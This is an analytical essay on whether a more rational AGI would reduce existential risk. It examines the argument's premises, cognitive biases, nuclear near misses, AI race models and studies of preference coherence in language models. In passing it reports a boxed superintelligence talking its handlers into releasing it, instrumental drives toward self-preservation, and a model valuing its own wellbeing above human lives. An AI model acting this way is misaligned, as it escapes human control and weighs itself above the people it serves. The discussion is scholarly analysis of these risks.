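# Would a more rational AGI lower existential risk compared with human decision-making?

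## The claim, its four premises and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of intellectual work. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, for example under a worldwide tyranny that never ended. Many who write about the two treat AGI as the danger. Others argue that humanity would be safer if an AGI made or guided the decisions on which survival depends, because people misjudge rare and enormous dangers and an AGI might judge them better.

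The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is an early statement of the idea. It discusses superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and so is more capable than an AGI that only matches people. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be better than humans at working out which policies lead to which results. He also argued that it could help reduce or remove other existential risks, including the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. He said these benefits depend on the top-level goal its designers choose, and warned that humanity's entire future might depend on their choosing it correctly.

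### The argument in four premises

The claim breaks down into four premises:

1. A large share of existential risk comes from human failures of reasoning.
2. An AGI would be more rational than people in those respects.
3. The AGI's goals or its interests would lead it to spare humans.
4. The existential risk that the AGI adds is smaller than the risk it removes.

If all four premises hold, existential risk is lower with the AGI than without it. Premise 4 would be enough by itself, since it already makes that comparison, and the other three are reasons someone might believe it. A critic therefore can't refute the claim just by showing that an AGI might turn on people, because a small chance of that could be worth accepting to remove a larger danger. Showing that people reason badly and machines reason well wouldn't establish the claim either, because it doesn't settle what the machine would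 do with its reasoning.

Premise 1 covers only harm caused by poor reasoning, such as misreading a warning or neglecting a probability, so a test of it has to leave out harm that comes from malice or from nature. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) argued that advancing technology lets individuals and small groups do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources, while humans lose the ability to monitor what others are building. His example is a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training who team up with terrorists. That danger is real, but it falls outside Premise 1 because these people need not be reasoning badly to pursue a terrible goal.

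The words "in those respects" matter just as much in premise 2. Bostrom thought that artificial intellects might easily guard against some human errors and biases, but might also be more prone to other mistakes that even the most hapless person would avoid. A high average score across many tasks is therefore weak evidence for this premise. The premise depends on how the system performs on the kinds of judgement that lead people towards catastrophe, and on whether it makes new kinds of error.

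Premise 3 is about an agent, a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. For someone saving for a house, money is an instrumental goal. An AGI might spare humans because their welfare is among its final goals, or because living humans are useful for another of its goals. In the second case, humans could stop being useful. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. This gives some reason to expect conflict between an AGI and humans.

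A popular version of premise 3 comes from the entrepreneur Elon Musk. In July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", arguing that a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than the planets, moons and asteroids (Rachel Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). Even if it did, interest would be a poor guarantee of protection, since biologists collect specimens of the species that fascinate them. Shin also recalled a 1967 short story in which a computer that has destroyed humanity keeps five survivors alive to torture them.

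Bostrom supported premise 4 with an argument about the order in which technologies arrive. He reasoned that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face its dangers. If it arrived before advanced nanotechnology, it could help with the dangers of nanotechnology, but if it arrived afterwards, humanity would have to survive both in turn. He concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" seemed to minimise the overall risk. Taking great care conflicts with building it quickly, however. The argument works only if superintelligence is coming anyway and waiting longer would not make it safer by enough to outweigh the dangers of waiting.

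Others have defended premise 4 by arguing that the added risk will probably be small. In *Don't worry about superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar distinguished unsolved problems that people can rationally expect to solve from those they cannot, and put unfriendly superintelligence in the first group. He granted that this does not eliminate the threat. His argument depends on his forecast that research will solve the problem, so it does not support handing decisions to a system built before that happens.

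*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. This more recent argument does not defend premise 4, despite the resemblance, because its models take a person-affecting stance, which means roughly that they evaluate outcomes by what is good for people who already exist. By that measure, the death of everyone now alive from old age is a huge loss, but it is not an existential catastrophe if their descendants flourish. In the paper's online post, Bostrom explained that he had planned a second analysis, from the standpoint of minimising existential risk, and had set it aside for future work.

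### Three senses of "rational"

The word "rational" appears in premise 2 and does much of its work, unannounced, in premise 3. It has at least three senses.

Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs that fit the evidence. Instrumental rationality is choosing actions that serve the goals one already has. The introductory essay *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality* ties the first to logic and probability theory and the second to decision theory. It notes that the two can conflict, since a person can spend so long perfecting their beliefs that they achieve less of what they want.

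Substantive rationality is having rational goals, if goals can be rational or irrational at all. The standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, and Bostrom (2012) discusses it in *The Superintelligent Will*. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He therefore prefers great suffering on a future Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. He makes no factual mistake and may be an excellent planner, but Parfit held that his preference is still irrational.

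Bostrom takes no side on whether Parfit was right. He observes only that such a man could have impeccable instrumental rationality. He therefore uses "intelligence" rather than "rationality" in his orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The philosopher David Chalmers has discussed an opposing argument from Kant, which holds that a more rational being would also be more moral.

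How well the four premises are supported depends on what "more rational" means. If it means having more accurate beliefs, premise 2 can be tested with forecasts and questions with known answers. But premise 3 does not follow from premise 2, because an agent can know that people want to live and have no wish to let them. If "more rational" means being better at reaching goals, premise 2 can also be tested, but whether the agent spares humans depends on its goals, and greater skill makes a hostile agent more dangerous. If it means substantive rationality, premise 3 is nearly secure, provided that destroying humanity is contrary to reason and the agent acts rationally in this sense. But there is then no evidence for premise 2, since good forecasts and plans do not show that a system's goals are rational.

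The claim sounds strongest when a speaker does not choose between these senses. Evidence about forecasting and planning supports calling the AGI "more rational", and the listener, who associates the word with being reasonable and decent, assumes that it also has good goals. Musk's "truth-seeking" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean skill at finding the truth, which is epistemic rationality, or wanting the truth for its own sake, which is a final goal, and a system could have either one without the other. Bostrom distinguished ability from motivation even when he was most hopeful about machine ethics. He wrote that a superintelligence could answer moral questions more accurately than humans, so far as those questions have correct answers that reasoning can reach, but that it would be up to its designers to specify its original motivations.

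Opponents of the claim face a similar charge. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the usual argument for AI risk to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first requires general intelligence, which is human intelligence to a greater degree and so includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. The second requires instrumental intelligence, as in chess computers that differ in strength but all have the same aim. If the meaning shifts, the argument is invalid. Häggström (2021) replied that the standard argument remains viable when the concepts are analysed carefully. Even if Müller and Cannon are right, their argument gives little support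 to the claim that AGI would make humanity safer. They show at most that a generally intelligent system could reconsider its goals, while premise 3 requires that it end up with goals under which humans survive.

### Expected utility

Decision theory defines instrumental rationality precisely. An agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A rational agent in this sense takes the action with the highest expected utility. Müller and Cannon stress that this is a standard for how one ought to choose, and that people often fall short of it.

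Suppose an agent has two plans for the same project, and success is worth 100. Plan A succeeds with probability 0.9 but has a 0.2 chance of harming bystanders. Plan B succeeds with probability 0.8 and harms nobody. An agent that is indifferent to the harm values plan A at 0.9 × 100 = 90 and plan B at 0.8 × 100 = 80, so it picks A. An agent that counts the harm as −100 subtracts 0.2 × 100 = 20 from plan A, which lowers its value to 70, so it picks B.

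| | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm counts for nothing | 90 | 80 | A |
| Harm counts as minus 100 | 90 − 20 = 70 | 80 | B |

Both agents are equally rational. They have the same beliefs about the probabilities and make no arithmetic errors. Each agent's preferences are also coherent, as the theory requires. They do not contradict one another, so a single utility function can describe them. The agents differ only in the value they put on the bystanders. An agent will choose plan A if it rates the harm as less bad than minus 50, so even an agent with some concern for bystanders may endanger them.

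If a more careful forecast in this example raises the chance of harm under plan A from 0.2 to 0.4, the agent that counts the harm lowers its score for plan A from 70 to 50 and is further from choosing it. The indifferent agent still scores plan A at 90 because it gives the harm no weight. Greater accuracy protects the bystanders only if the agent already cares about them, or if someone else learns the forecast and has the power to stop the plan.

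### Adviser and decision-maker

An AGI might advise people, who then decide and can say no, or it might decide in their place. Bostrom did not separate the two when he wrote that humans could delegate many "investigations and decisions" to a superintelligence. In his main example, the system gives advice. People unsure how to value an outcome could ask it to estimate what they would have concluded after very long and careful thought.

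If an AGI only advises, humans make the final choice according to their own goals, so less depends on premise 3. The benefit is also less certain, because officials may ignore or misunderstand a sound warning, and the advice itself may do damage. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI systems could help to trigger a nuclear war by amplifying leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and overloading them with information during a crisis. An AGI might be better at choosing what to tell a president, but the president would still have to absorb the advice within minutes and would be no more rational than before. The power to refuse advice also offers little protection against a sufficiently persuasive adviser. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer and able to communicate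 only by text might persuade its handlers to release it.

Goertzel proposed a full version of the AI as decision-maker. His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge force of robots. It would choose whatever actions it "rationally calculates" will best serve a set of preprogrammed goals, which it would be strongly inhibited from changing. Those goals include preventing technologies that threaten its work, avoiding actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose, and giving up control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. To the objection that power corrupts, Goertzel replied that the saying describes human psychology and isn't a law of intelligent systems. That is a fair answer to the fear that good goals will decay, but it doesn't help if the goals were wrong at the start or the system misreads them.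 He conceded that this problem has no perfect solution. As a safeguard, he included the goal of staying open-minded about whether it has misinterpreted its other goals, but he admitted that the system could misinterpret that one too.

Evidence that people make better forecasts with a machine's help therefore supports the adviser version but gives almost no support to Goertzel's. An AGI that made the decisions could prevent errors that an adviser can only point out, but nobody could overrule it, and the claim would depend entirely on premise 3.

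It is also unclear what counts as an existential catastrophe. The journal version of the proposal, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, allows for a guardian that holds off dramatically superhuman AI permanently, as well as one that only delays it. Under a permanent guardian, people might live long and comfortable lives but never again control their own future, which is known as disempowerment. Whether that is an existential catastrophe depends on the definition, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) finds the concept not completely clear. Greaves discusses, among other open questions, whether to define it by a loss of expected value or by a loss of potential. If the alternative was a high chance of extinction, life under a permanent guardian might do tolerably well on expected value but very badly on potential. Two people could therefore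 agree on everything the guardian would do and still disagree about whether it had lowered existential risk.

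## How much existential risk comes from human irrationality

People can cause a catastrophe by misjudging the evidence they have, but they can also cause one while reasoning well, either because their information is false or incomplete or because their interests conflict. Better reasoning by itself corrects only the misjudgments. Fixing bad information requires measurements, experiments or reliable communication, and resolving conflict requires changing what the parties want or stand to gain.

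Premise 1 therefore holds only if better reasoning by the same people, with the same information, goals and rivals, would remove a large share of existential risk.

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, since even reckless or greedy people need a world in which to pursue their aims. He concluded that "if the Earth is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake". But a mistake in this sense is any result that nobody wanted, and irrationality is only one source of those. Yudkowsky mentions the Castle Bravo nuclear test, in which physicists expected four to eight megatons and got 15 because their calculation, though otherwise correct, left out a reaction in lithium-7. A more cautious team might have allowed a wider margin for the unknown, but the physicists mainly lacked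 knowledge of that reaction.

Hindsight makes it hard to tell irrational decisions from reasonable ones that turned out badly, so anyone looking for irrationality in past disasters will tend to find too much of it. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, based on a real lawsuit, about a city that chose not to hire a watcher for its drawbridge. Of the people told only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. Of those also told that a flood had followed, 57% judged the city negligent.

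### Errors of judgement

Psychologists have found errors that bear on how people handle large dangers. One is scope neglect, the failure to care more when much more is at stake. In a study that Yudkowsky relies on, researchers told about 850 people that migrating birds were drowning in oil ponds, and asked how much they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. One group heard that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median offer was $25 in every group. In another study, a 600-fold increase in the risk of death from drinking water quadrupled the amount people would pay.

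The bird study tested whether such surveys measure value properly, and nobody in it had to pay, so part of the result may be a fault of the questionnaire. Scope neglect also may not always be an error of reasoning. Someone who really cares no more about 200,000 birds than about 2,000 has unusual values but may be acting on them sensibly, and a more rational assistant with the same values would offer the same amount. The finding supports premise 1 only to the extent that people would, on reflection, want to give the larger number more weight.

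The conjunction fallacy is the plainer mistake of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. This can never be true, yet an added detail often makes a story more convincing. In 1982 researchers tested for this fallacy in 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the suspension would follow. The typical estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

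Yudkowsky applied this to arguments that a technology is safe. A detailed argument may depend on every detail being true. If safety requires seven independent safeguards to work, and each works with probability 0.9, then all seven work with probability 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, so the chance that at least one fails is slightly more than half. People tend to overestimate the chance that everything goes right.

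Overconfidence makes this worse. Researchers asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answers to 1,000 questions. About 20 of the answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did.

These results make it likely that people who manage dangerous technologies make similar errors, but don't measure how much of the danger comes from those errors. The errors can make a risk seem larger or smaller than it is, so an unbiased reasoner would worry more than people do about some risks and less about others. The forecasters in Istanbul overestimated the probability of a crisis because it came with a good story, and vivid stories of catastrophe can seem more likely than they are for the same reason.

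Some of the errors can also be reduced by simpler means than an AGI. In one experiment, 65% of students estimated that a larger share of men were over 55 and had had a heart attack than had had a heart attack at all. Only 11% made this mistake when the researchers asked about 100 particular men and first asked how many were over 55. Overconfidence is harder to correct. After feedback and a long explanation, the correct answers still fell outside one group's 98% confidence ranges 19% of the time, down from 34%.

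### Two nuclear near misses

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships and aircraft were pursuing the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2022), which publishes declassified documents, has collected testimony about the incident. B-59 surfaced at night because its batteries were exhausted. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower and met searchlights, low-flying aircraft and cannon fire. According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, Savitsky thought war had begun and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He calmed Savitsky down, and the order never reached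 the torpedo officer.

Ketov was not aboard, and the accounts differ. Arkhipov's only public statement, from 1997, does not mention his own part in the decision. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* carried a version in 2002, during a conference of veterans in Havana. In that version, Savitsky ordered his crew to assemble the torpedo, and Arkhipov told him that the condition for firing it, a ruptured hull, had not been met.

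Whether a calculating machine would have done better depends partly on which account is right. If the rule allowed firing only when the hull was ruptured, a machine that followed it would have held fire without anyone having to calm it. A machine would also have been less affected by the extreme temperatures that, according to the National Security Archive (2012), added to the danger aboard the Soviet submarines. But if the captain could fire once war had started, the machine would have had to judge from the lights and explosions whether it had. Reading a signal correctly, as Arkhipov did in Ketov's account, depends as much on perception and context as on calculation.

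On 31 October, the US Navy forced another Soviet submarine to the surface without knowing that it too carried a nuclear torpedo (Burr and Blanton, 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*). Even a perfectly rational American captain would have underestimated the risk because he did not know about the torpedo.

The false alarm of 26 September 1983 was also mainly a problem of missing information. A Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a malfunction. He later said that he had not expected a real attack to begin with so few missiles and had not fully trusted the new system. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches.

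A system that forwarded every high-confidence warning would have reported the one Petrov received to the Soviet leadership as an attack. A system that calculated probabilities might have done as well as Petrov, but only with the right inputs. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000 and that the satellites would certainly detect it. If they also raise a false alarm one night in 1,000, false alarms are 100 times as common as real ones, and an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. If they raise a false alarm one night in 10 million, that chance rises to about 99%. The false-alarm rate was hard to estimate because the system was new and nobody had a long record of its performance.

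Neither incident gives much support to premise 1. In 1962 one man's panic nearly caused a disaster, and another man's judgement prevented it, though in Ketov's version a blocked stairway also helped. In 1983 the man correctly judged that the machine was wrong. Both stories are famous because they ended well, so they are weak evidence of how often human judgement fails. Researchers have since tested AI models in simulated nuclear crises, which is a more direct comparison.

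### Conflict without error

Two countries can also end up in danger when neither makes a mistake. Suppose each must choose between restraining its weapons programme and racing ahead. The numbers below measure how much each country values each outcome, with country A's value first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If country B holds back, country A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so two rational countries both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

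An adviser that improved A's forecast of B's behavior would not change A's choice. If A thinks that B will restrain with probability p, the expected utility of restraining is 3p, and that of racing is 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p. Racing is better by 1 whatever p is. A treaty that lowered any racer's payoff by more than 1 would change A's choice, but somebody has to enforce the treaty.

Errors can still matter, because leaders may misjudge the payoffs. If a race would probably end in nuclear war, it might be worth −1 to each side instead of 1. Restraint, worth 0, would then be the better response to a rival that races. Leaders who underestimate the danger of a race may believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma when they are not, and clearer thinking could help them avoid the race.

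*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI despite knowing the danger. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

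A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

In the simplest case the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is an extra ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

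s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety, s = 1, if that formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower s. A larger μ raises it, because cutting corners matters less when skill decides the race.

Armstrong and colleagues then give the teams more information. When each team knows its own capability, weak teams take risks to keep up. When every capability is public, the leading team cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2, which means the largest possible difference in skill counts twice as much as dropping all precautions.

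| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no capability is known | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. This counts against using an AGI as an adviser, since telling each team exactly where it stood could make all of them less careful. However, the paper finds that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little.

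The model is deliberately simple and assumes that the teams choose once, dislike one another equally and know exactly how much risk each precaution removes. Real developers disagree about the danger, and one that underestimates it will take fewer precautions than the model predicts. In practice, the risks from error and conflict can add up, and removing the error would still leave the incentive to race.

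*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a chapter written for the collection *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, argues that problems such as climate change and poverty are hard partly because they require coordination on a huge scale among people and organisations that usually follow their own short-term interests. A solution must work, be morally acceptable to everyone and arrive in time. On this view, the main obstacle is political, and cleverer analysis would not remove it.

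The chapter acknowledges that an advanced AI might find a cheap and easy fix for the climate, which would help by changing the payoffs. In the arms-race table, an invention that reduced the lone racer's reward from 4 to 2 would make restraint each country's best choice if the other also held back. If both were already racing, though, neither would have a reason to stop alone, even after the invention. Intelligence can therefore reduce some risks of conflict through engineering. This is a point in favour of AGI, but it doesn't support premise 1, because the countries were not reasoning badly before the invention.

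### Estimates by cause

Forecasters divide existential risk by hazard, and no survey divides it into error, ignorance and conflict. The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known early estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 6, with 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. These figures were his own considered judgements, not the output of a statistical model.

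*Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) reports a later study by Karger and colleagues that included 32 AI experts, 48 experts on other existential risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions. The figures below are their median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100.

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts on that cause |
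|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3.0% |
| Nuclear technology | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Experts and superforecasters both rated AI about five times as dangerous as nuclear technology, whereas Ord rated it 100 times as dangerous. Ord's estimates cover existential catastrophes that don't kill everyone, but that alone doesn't explain the difference in ratios. The experts' estimates are seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

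Mandel also gives July 2023 figures from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. If a global catastrophe occurs, the users gave a 41% chance that AI would be the cause, 33% for nuclear war, 27% for biotechnology, 5% for climate change or geoengineering and 3% for nanotechnology. These add up to 109%, which is possible only if some catastrophes have more than one cause. Different sets of people answered each question, so each forecaster may have been consistent, but the total is a reason to treat the figures as rough.

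All these numbers rest heavily on judgement. Mandel points out that there are no closely comparable past cases for estimating the chance that a misaligned AGI would destroy humanity, so both sides rely on loose analogies. Opinion can also change quickly. Between November 2022 and July 2023, the forecast date on Metaculus for an AI catastrophe, if one happens this century, moved from 2050 to 2038. ChatGPT appeared during that period, and the change may have been a sensible response to evidence or a reaction to a vivid example. Overconfidence also affects estimates of existential risk as much as any others. Yudkowsky reckoned that when an expert calls something a million to one without data or a well-tested model, the true odds are probably more like 20 to 1.

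Even exact figures for each hazard would not settle premise 1. A single percentage for nuclear war covers wars started by a misread warning, a faulty satellite or a calculated threat that neither side could safely withdraw. AI is also the largest hazard in every one of these sets of estimates. Some of that risk may well come from human error, such as developers overrating their precautions. But if such an error produces a dangerous AGI, it happens before the AGI exists, so the AGI's rationality cannot prevent it.

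## Whether an AGI would be more rational than people

Even where human misjudgement makes a situation dangerous, an AGI would help only if it judged that kind of situation better than people do. Premise 2 is that it would. Support for this comes partly from a theoretical argument that advanced AI systems will rid themselves of irrationality, and partly from tests of existing systems.

### The cost of circular preferences

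Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. It pays a trader $1 to swap A for C, then $1 to swap C for B, and finally $1 to swap B for A. The agent preferred each swap to refusing, yet it ends with A again and is $3 poorer. After 100 rounds it would be $300 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving AI systems will work to remove such losses, and so will come to approximate rational economic behaviour. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) explains why he expected AI to go further than people or animals. Markets and natural selection punish irrational behaviour only where a competitor is already exploiting it. An AI that can examine and rewrite its own program could look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, and it would have a reason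 to fix them because each one threatens its goals. At the limit of this process, the system would maximise expected utility. Omohundro thought that the result could be very dangerous.

He relied on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It sets four conditions on an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
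- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: an agent that ranks B between A and C will give up B for a gamble between A and C if A is likely enough, and will keep B if C is likely enough.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B still does so if both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it maximised expected utility. But as *AI prediction case study 5* points out, the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become rational in this sense. That conclusion requires a further argument that breaking the conditions leaves the AI worse off and that the AI will use resources to avoid the loss.

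Coherent beliefs can also be inaccurate. A perfectly coherent system that gave too much weight to the satellite warnings would still have mistaken the 1983 false alarm for an attack.

### Why an AGI might stay partly incoherent

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) sets out a careful version of the argument and rejects it. One objection is that some agents break the conditions without ever facing a certain loss. Bales imagines an AI that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would pay a penny to avoid any risk of that outcome, however small. This breaks the continuity condition, but each penny buys a reduction in risk, so the AI is not losing money for nothing. Someone who regards human extinction as infinitely bad has similar preferences.

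Completeness is more disputed. Bales notes that the philosopher Elliott Thornley has denied that any money-pump argument can establish it for AGI. A person may be unable to rank a career in medicine against one in music, even if the medical job pays an extra $100 a year. That person is not indifferent, because if the two careers were exactly equal in value, any small bonus would decide between them. If the person trades medicine with the bonus for music, and then music for medicine without the bonus, they lose $100 a year for nothing. But they can prevent this by following the rule of never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Provided they know which offers are coming, the rule never makes them act against a preference, and they can stay undecided between the careers without losing anything.

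Thornley concluded that no theorem shows that agents that don't maximise expected utility will pursue plans that are worse by their own standards. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for his narrower purpose of predicting how an AGI would behave.

Even when a money pump is possible, removing it may not be worth the effort. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose that on a three-member board, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, although each member's preferences are consistent. Boards keep voting, presumably because such cycles do little harm in practice or voting has other benefits.

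An AGI's developers, or the AGI itself, would face a similar choice. A circular preference does little harm unless someone discovers it, wants to exploit it and can supply the goods. A swindler can deceive even a perfectly coherent agent with false information, so improving the agent's understanding of finance or its ability to detect lies might do more good than making it more coherent. An agent with a detailed picture of the world also cannot, in practice, calculate expected utility exactly. Omohundro himself said that an AI would remove its irrationalities only if this was "not too expensive in terms of resources".

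Bales's final objection is that a coherent agent could do anything. Someone might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to get the apple back. This person seems to be the victim of a money pump, but may have wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. An observer who can choose any utility function can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility. The description becomes informative only once the observer knows something about what the agent values.

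Bales accepts a weaker claim, that the effort to make AI competent will probably push it towards coherence, especially in situations it meets often or in which people are likely to exploit it. This gives only limited support to premise 2, because decisions that could end in human extinction are rare, and an agent that gets one wrong may have no later chance to correct the habit that led to it.

### Coherent preferences in current models

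Researchers can look for the same trend in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train these models to predict text. In this research, a preference is a tendency to choose one option over another, and it implies nothing about whether the model has feelings.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They made 23 models choose between pairs of these outcomes, varying the order, and then tested whether a single utility function could explain each model's choices. The method gives every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much that utility wavers. The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

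P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

This utility function predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained circular preferences, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce them in 25%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the weighted average of its outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

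These results show more consistency than a model that only repeated its training text might produce, but most of them concern stated preferences between two short descriptions. Averaging over both orders of the options also hides one kind of inconsistency, because a model that always picked the first option would be scored as indifferent.

The models' values were consistent but not necessarily good. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that its own wellbeing was worth more than that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may deny favouring people from one country over those from another. Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, but they generally opposed outcomes that would give an AI coercive power. Evidence of coherence therefore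 supports premise 2 but doesn't settle premise 3.

One finding doesn't fit textbook rationality. As models grew, a hyperbolic curve described their choices between money now and money later increasingly well, as it does for people. Mazeika and colleagues stress that such a curve gives the distant future considerable weight, but it can also make plans unstable. Suppose an agent values a sum by dividing it by one plus the number of months it must wait. It values $100 now at 100 and $150 next month at 75, so it takes the $100. But it values $100 in ten months at about 9.1 and $150 in eleven months at 12.5, so it plans to wait for the $150, then takes the $100 instead when the ten months have passed.

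### Random and systematic errors

A model can rank outcomes consistently and still behave erratically during a long task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. If the right answer is 0 and a model always answers 2, its squared error is 4, all from bias. If it answers 2 half the time and −2 the other half, its average squared error is still 4, but all from variance. The researchers call the share of the error due to variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 when the model always makes the same mistake and 1 when its mistakes are purely random.

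The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors became. Hard questions take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones.

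Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but at least as incoherent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

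A rising share of random errors doesn't mean a system has become less reliable. In this invented example, the larger model makes fewer errors of both kinds, but a larger share of its errors is random.

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Larger model | 5 | 15 | 20 | 75% |

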